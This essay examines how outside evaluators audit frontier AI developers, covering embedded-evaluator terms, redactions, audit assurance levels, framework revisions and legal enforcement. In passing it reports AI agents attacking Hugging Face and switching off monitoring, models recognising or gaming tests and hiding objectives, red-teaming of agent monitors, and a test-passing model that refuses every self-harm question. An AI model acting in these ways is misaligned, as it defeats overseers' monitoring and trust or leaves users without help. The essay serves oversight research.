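An evaluator who repeats a developer's test can catch mistakes and invented results. For example, repeating OpenAI's Cyber Range test would confirm or correct GPT-5.3-Codex's score and show how many attempts at each scenario succeeded, but not whether the scenarios resemble real networks.

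A different test can expose weaknesses that the developer did not look for. OpenAI describes this as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. But when two tests disagree, differences between the tests may be the cause. This may be why Irregular's results for GPT-5.3-Codex looked worse than OpenAI's.

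An evaluator can also examine the developer's argument from its evidence without testing the model, which can reveal problems that no model test could find. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the published risk report afterwards. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

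The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex needed this kind of review most, because it was mainly about how OpenAI had read its own safety framework.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the company announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network).

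Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

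According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question really depends on them. The METR team also works in isolation, so METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means fewer colleagues can catch the team's mistakes.

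Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a government and have a legal right to be there, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

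| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
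| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information; evaluators can disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
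| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

Reinforcement learning, in the third row, trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that one run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second project, on monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

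Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, and that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumour out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether testimony against it is published. As a safeguard, Apollo can report a refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The inspectors who disagreed over Douma had no comparable way to record gaps in their evidence.

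Critics thought the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently fired, also saw the terms as a retreat. They have a grievance against the company, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, said he saw outside auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

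The scope of the four projects matters more to the disputes in California than the Slack messages do. thezvi notes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors could therefore all do excellent work without establishing whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed further safeguards or whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical.

Evaluators also need to publish quickly, because developers replace their models every few months. In October, METR asked developers to allow timely publication. Its November report on Anthropic came out a week after the work ended. Apollo's four months at OpenAI, however, were longer than the time between the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

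### Auditors under the White House Accord

OpenAI said the four agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

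After a meeting with the companies in December, the White House announced dates for these steps, which The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

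A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls should monitor models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into other systems. An auditor applying this test in July could have reported a clear failure at OpenAI, which learned of its agents' attack from the victim.

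The same test would have been much less useful in February, when the complaint was about missing safeguards. An auditor who checks only whether existing controls work as the company intended could pass all of them without asking what was missing. The signatories left open whether any auditor's finding should have legal force.

### AI Assurance Levels

Independent audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must accept without verifying.

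| Level | What the auditor can speak to | What it assumes about deception | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The information the company supplies is largely honest | A baseline for all advanced AI; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, using more non-public information | The auditor relies less on the company's statements but cannot rule out serious deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
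| AAL-3 | A fuller range of the company's systems, processes and risks | The auditor takes still less on trust but cannot fully rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with the most confidence | The auditor does not assume honesty, and can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. The projects at OpenAI have deep access but address narrow questions, so the conclusions they can support resemble those of AAL-1. No arrangement in late 2026 comes near AAL-4. If a company kept a model or records entirely secret, its evaluators might never know to ask for them.

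Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want those findings to lapse when the conditions change. A finding about one version of a model would expire when the developer changed the model, unless the auditor checked again.

The proposal has its own conflict of interest, because its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if developers need more auditing. The recommendation for more audits therefore deserves close scrutiny, but the conflict does not make the distinction between the levels less useful.

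### Dependence on the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In early October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks, though Anthropic, at least, soon softened its position. Anthropic said this was not an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

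METR and Redwood said OpenAI's comments on their Hugging Face report affected its structure, emphasis and tone, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

METR depends less on AI companies for money. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies, though they give it access and tokens (free use of their models). Goodfire is in a more awkward position, because its work at OpenAI mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have declined the offer.

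Dependence damages favourable findings more than unfavourable ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an unbiased evaluator confirms 90 per cent of true safety claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 in favour of the claim, and its rejection has a ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8 against it. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that pressure or deception leads the evaluator to approve the claim whatever the truth. The ratio for an approval falls to

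(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.93/0.44 ≈ 2.1

while the ratio for a rejection stays the same:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.1) = 8

| Chance of approval whatever the truth | Strength of an approval | Strength of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 8 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 8 |

The last column assumes that the pressure is equally likely whether a claim is true or false. If a company deceives its evaluator only when it has something to hide, a 30 per cent chance that the deception works also lowers the strength of a rejection, to 0.56/0.10 = 5.6. Even so, a critic who dismisses every embedded evaluator as captured should take it seriously when one criticises its host.

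METR did so in November, when it reported that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. This weakens the suspicion that METR was biased towards alarming results, which bring attention to an organisation that studies AI risk.

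Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce auditors' dependence on developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs at developers. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures are sensible, but a developer could still refuse to invite a strict auditor back unless auditors had a guaranteed right of access.

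### Redacted evidence

The November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, also shows how damaging secrecy can be. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October, in a separate project from the six embedded evaluators' work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

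Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Anyone can test a released model, so outsiders can check part of the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's estimate on the same kind of index was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The two estimates are compatible, but outsiders without access to the unreleased models cannot repeat METR's calculation.

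Outsiders have even less evidence about what is causing the speed-up and whether it will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, the public will have to choose between them without seeing the evidence on possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted.

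Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety reason is a good one if the redacted material explains how to speed up research. But both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one decided a particular case.

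The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals or lose them to thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR limits its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

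An evaluator can at least judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the extent of the redactions and the reasons given for them. A second evaluator with the same access could go further and examine the hidden evidence itself, as allied governments did with the secret American evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile. Like those governments, the evaluator would depend on the files being accurate. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The board committees promised under the White House Accord would be well suited to read them, although they belong to the companies under examination.

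### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check some results without trusting either the developer or the evaluator. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model. A hash function, written H, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If W stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, and r is a secret random number that makes guessing harder, the fingerprint is

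c = H(W, r)

The developer then runs the model on test questions x and publishes its answers y. With them it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the developer knows some W and r for which

H(W, r) = c and f(W, x) = y

where f(W, x) means the output of the model with weights W on questions x. Anyone can check the proof, and nobody learns the weights. The main obstacle is cost, because producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. A cyberattack test that lasts for hours is harder still, since the proof would have to cover the simulated network as well as the model.

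Secure hardware is an alternative that requires less computation. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory and then sign a statement identifying the program and the model file it used. An evaluator checks the signature with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The test runs at close to normal speed, but the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Researchers have broken such defences, often with physical access to the machine, which a developer testing in its own data centre would have.

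Both methods prove only that a particular model gave particular answers. A developer could run a test 50 times and supply proof of only the best result, unless it had to commit in advance to the number of runs. A proof also would not show that customers receive the model with that fingerprint, that the test measures the right ability or that the model did not recognise the test. Volkswagen, for example, could have proved that its cars passed laboratory emissions tests, even though their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them.

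Much of the evidence in the November report, such as interviews and forecasts, is also not model output, so these proofs would not have replaced most of what Anthropic redacted. Brundage and colleagues do not yet consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically feasible, and recommend funding research and early trials. In the meantime, they suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share, although the Hugging Face investigators' experience with AI analysts is not encouraging.

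Fingerprints alone take little effort and could already help with missing transcripts. If a developer's software sent an outside body the fingerprint of every transcript as it was created, investigators could see on their first day which transcripts they had not received. They could also detect later changes to a transcript, because its fingerprint would no longer match. The software would have to be out of reach of the models it recorded, since OpenAI's agents have already switched off monitoring.

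## Whether disputed results should bind AI developers

A developer could give outside evaluators full access, accept every result they report and still release the model unchanged. Whether it should be free to do so depends on what "binding" means, because people use the word for different duties.

### Four meanings of "bind"

From the least demanding to the most, a developer might have to:

- report truthfully, by publishing its results in full, including the unflattering ones, and not misdescribing them;
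- keep its own safety framework, by applying the safeguards it promised when a result meets one of its thresholds;
- accept an outside evaluator's finding, and act on it, unless it can rebut the finding;
- obey a stop order, by halting a model's training, use or release when a regulator or court tells it to.

A developer that only has to report truthfully can publish an alarming result and carry on. If it must also follow its own safety framework, it has to act on the result, but it wrote the framework and usually decides how to interpret it. A duty to accept outside findings puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a stop order takes the decision away from it.

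### What current and proposed laws require

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), signatories must maintain a safety framework and assess it at least once a year. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. A signatory could apparently revise a threshold it found inconvenient, provided it told the AI Office and the new version still met the code's criteria.

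New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The stated aim of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, is to create "more transparency". The Act gives large developers much the same duties as California's SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The legislature cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act also lets a new state office make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This power may matter more than the fines if the office uses it to make vague duties precise.

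Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to comply with their published frameworks and pay for an independent audit every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor judges whether the company substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report. This is close to a duty to accept outside findings, but the published summaries of the law mention no duty to act on them.

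The two sources also disagree about which version of the audit report the state receives. The first describes a redacted report, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says officials get the full one. If officials see only the redacted version, they will have no more evidence than the public when a company disputes an audit. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance starts a year before the other main duties, so during 2027 Illinois can punish a developer for lying about its framework but not for ignoring it.

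Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would allow stop orders. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk covered by the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

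Several specialists thought this bar was too high. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, said officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments. He also objected that the government would not license the auditors, who might then compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

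Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Calvin believes it would also stop state courts from halting a model. If he is right, a future case like California's lawsuit against OpenAI could end in penalties but not a suspension.

Anthropic has some reason to fear a government that can act alone. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls forced the company to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and it restored access on 1 July. Bullock accepts that limiting emergency powers might make sense for someone who distrusts the executive. But requiring a judge's approval already deals with most of that worry. A judge could issue a short-term order on moderate evidence and demand much stronger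 evidence to extend it, whereas Anthropic's draft bill sets the same high standard of evidence for issuing and extending an order.

### The case for binding force

A promise does little to constrain a company that can reinterpret it once it becomes burdensome. OpenAI, for example, said what its framework had meant about safeguards for autonomous models in the same document in which it reported a model's High rating.

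Companies' safety frameworks are often loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and nobody can hold a company to wording that loose. Several measured their risk against competitors', so all of them could lower their standards together without any one appearing to add risk. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

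Version 3 of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, according to Calvin's summary in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the framework as a plan that depends on trust, since the company can change it at any time.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) concedes that the company cannot publicly share everything relevant to its safety work. If critics have to prove that a threshold has been crossed, the company can win the dispute by keeping that evidence private, even when it has good reasons to do so.

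Both problems arose together in November 2026. Days after METR put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at about 1.9 times, the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not met its threshold for accelerating AI research. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's report. Anthropic could reply that METR's figure was for a different and somewhat more advanced internal model. Anthropic controls what an outsider would need to judge that reply, namely the evidence it redacted and a precise reading of the threshold, which it had updated since its previous risk report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

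One reply is that companies restrain themselves without compulsion. Dario Amodei, answering Calvin, listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these were costly. These decisions are good evidence of Anthropic's past intentions, but not of what the company will do at the next threshold or what a less careful competitor will do.

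A stronger reply is that frameworks have to change, because developers wrote the early ones before the abilities they describe existed, and a threshold tied to an obsolete test doesn't protect anyone. A law can let developers revise their frameworks for future models while holding each model to the version in force when its testing began. It would help if outsiders could see what had changed.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

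Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often they can. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with anything each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had at least two labelled versions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, recording whether each was kept, strengthened, weakened, dropped, moved to another document or newly added.

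A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it obliged the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that the account missed altogether and P the number that it only hinted at, then

strict silent rate = (S + P)/M

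lenient silent rate = S/M

The eight pairs that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these and only hinted at another 134. An account hints at a change if, for example, it reports that safeguards have become less prescriptive without identifying which ones. The strict rate counts hints as omissions, giving 252 changes (64 per cent), while the lenient rate counts only the 118 (30 per cent). xAI made four revisions and published no account of any of them.

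Companies weakened commitments more often than they strengthened them, and were less likely to mention it when they did. Excluding new commitments, 230 of the 306 material changes across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Where companies gave an account of their changes, they did not mention 70 per cent of these on the strict measure, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

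Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An evaluator could compare an estimate like METR's 1.9 with a threshold of 2 much more easily than with "historical rates".

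Zhu designed the categories and made the final coding decisions. Claude models, whose maker is one of the companies under study, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the checks. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, the strict rate was 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under Zhu's codes for the same sample. The main result therefore does not depend on one run of one model, but a check by people would be more convincing. The rate also depends on the unit counted, falling from 64 per cent by commitment to 49 per cent by section.

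As Zhu says, the study does not show that companies deliberately hid changes. People who write a changelog may describe only the changes they care about. Weakening a commitment is also not always bad, since a company may drop one because it was useless.

California's law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a company changed its framework but can leave out what changed. He found no sign that companies had become less likely to omit changes since the law took effect. He proposes that they list every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, would provide most of this information. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, to version 3.0. In its account of that revision, Anthropic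 omitted 27 of the 86 material changes and only hinted at another 31.

This rule would be easy to adopt, because the developer already knows what it changed. Critics could use a list of changes to object before the next model was ready, though the list would not stop a developer from weakening a promise.

### The case against binding force

If a safety test measures the wrong thing, a law that makes its result binding would enforce the mistake. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it fails a user in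 crisis who needs support. A legal minimum refusal rate would give developers a reason to build that model.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that a proxy task supports a safety claim only if a model that fails the proxy could not succeed at the dangerous task. If the model could do the dangerous task in a way nobody anticipated, failing the proxy is weak evidence that it is safe. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading these tests as a scientist reads a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support.

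This objection is a strong reason not to write particular tests or scores into a statute. It is a much weaker reason not to make a company follow its own framework, because the company chose the test and can choose a better one for its next model. The objection also applies to voluntary decisions. Anthropic says it uses safety tests to decide whether a model is ready to release, and a test good enough for that decision should be good enough to bind the company.

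Binding results might also discourage testing. Suppose that a developer thinks a voluntary test has a probability q of revealing a dangerous ability, that this result would cost it C in safeguards and delay, and that knowing the answer is worth B. It will run the test only if

B > qC

Suppose a test is worth $2 million to a developer and has a 20% chance of a bad result, which would cost the developer $5 million. The expected cost is $1 million, so the developer runs the test. If the law raises the cost of a bad result to $50 million, the expected cost is $10 million and the developer is better off skipping the test. The usual remedy is to require the test and treat a missing result as a bad one. Skipping the test then costs the full amount for certain, while running it costs that amount only if the result is bad, so the developer should always run it.

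That works for tests a regulator has thought to require, but it doesn't help the exploratory work in which researchers find problems nobody expected. This work is already fragile. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. The company had good safety reasons, but it will learn less about how its models behave online while the pause lasts. The law could protect exploratory work by letting bad results trigger safeguards and reserving fines for concealment.

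The most fundamental objection is that good behaviour in tests cannot prove that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider a model that conceals an objective during testing. Its test record is the same as that of a model without the objective, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1, however good the tests are. They call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the evidence, or if that kind of evidence could not support the claim. In their view, laws are increasingly based on the assumption that someone can verify that a model has no hidden objectives, while outside verifiers mostly see only what a model does.

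Seth and Sankarapu limit the argument to such claims of absence. They accept that ordinary tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently. A law can therefore give test results legal force on those questions without treating them as settling claims of absence.

AI companies have published evidence both for and against relying on test results. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did better on one of its tests also tended to do better in real use. Surprisingly, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable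 tests. Tests therefore still help to compare current models, but these findings offer little reassurance about a model that deliberately hides something.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well, for example with a linear probe, a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If those rates held elsewhere, an honest response would be about 20 to 99 times as likely to pass the probe as a deceptive one (0.99/0.05 to 0.99/0.01). When a model successfully hides its aim, a test of outward behaviour gives a ratio of 1.

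But the researchers needed access to the model's weights, and the same rates might not hold for a deception nobody had staged. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware can currently handle such checks for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. They propose a voluntary trial and say that if it fails, governments should narrow the safety claims they ask companies to support.

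### How much a clean record can show

Even if a model hides nothing, evaluators need a great many runs to show that a failure is rare. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in any one run and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

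Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first row matches Claude Opus 5.5's record of no failures in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because if customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would fail 1,000 of them.

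The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. An evaluator who repeats 100 scenarios 300 times each has 30,000 runs but knows little about the 101st scenario. Test recognition weakens the bound further. If a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other (1 − r)n runs are informative, and the bound on its failure rate when it does not suspect a test becomes

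3/((1 − r)n)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound after 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 |
| All | No bound |

A sensible rule would treat good and bad results differently, because a confirmed failure shows that a model sometimes fails but clean runs, however many, cannot rule failure out. A bad result would trigger safeguards unless the developer rebutted it, for example by showing that the test was faulty. A good result would not by itself entitle the developer to remove monitoring or other protections. This answers much of the objection that tests cannot prove safety, because the rule does not depend on such proof.

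### Rules for handling a dispute

Most of the practical difficulty comes in the weeks when a developer and its critics disagree about a test result and nobody has ruled on it yet. Four fairly modest rules could help.

One approach is to settle the burden and standard of proof before anyone knows the results. OpenAI used two standards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It required safeguards for one ability because it could not rule that ability out, but not for another because it had no firm evidence of it. A framework could state which standard applies to each threshold. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that, before testing, an independent body set minimum pass marks that the developer and evaluator could raise but not lower. For severe risks, the burden should usually fall on the developer because it has the evidence. American regulators put the burden on Volkswagen when they withheld its 2016 certificates.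 A developer may be unable to prove a negative, so the rule has to specify what evidence would be enough.

Developers should also have to explain conflicting results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises companies for usually not explaining why their results indicate safety, even when the model's scores look strong. Whenever an evaluator's result contradicts a company's own, the company could be required to respond in writing within perhaps two weeks, stating which part of the evaluator's result it rejects and what new evidence would change its mind. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's specific safety claims, which would make these responses easier to write and check. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little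 weight in decisions. A duty to explain gives a finding some weight without assuming that the evaluator is right.

Temporary safeguards are justified when their burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent. If wrongly adding monitoring and identity checks for a month does 1 unit of harm, and leaving them out of a dangerous model does 20, they are worth adding once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar argument. It found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but considered Anthropic largely justified in adding precautions because the tests had left the risk plausible. Temporary measures need an end date. Without one, a weak accusation could restrict a model indefinitely, and a developer facing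 only light safeguards would have no reason to resolve the dispute quickly. The rule should also specify what happens if the date passes without a decision. For the most severe risks, the safeguards should stay in place until there is one.

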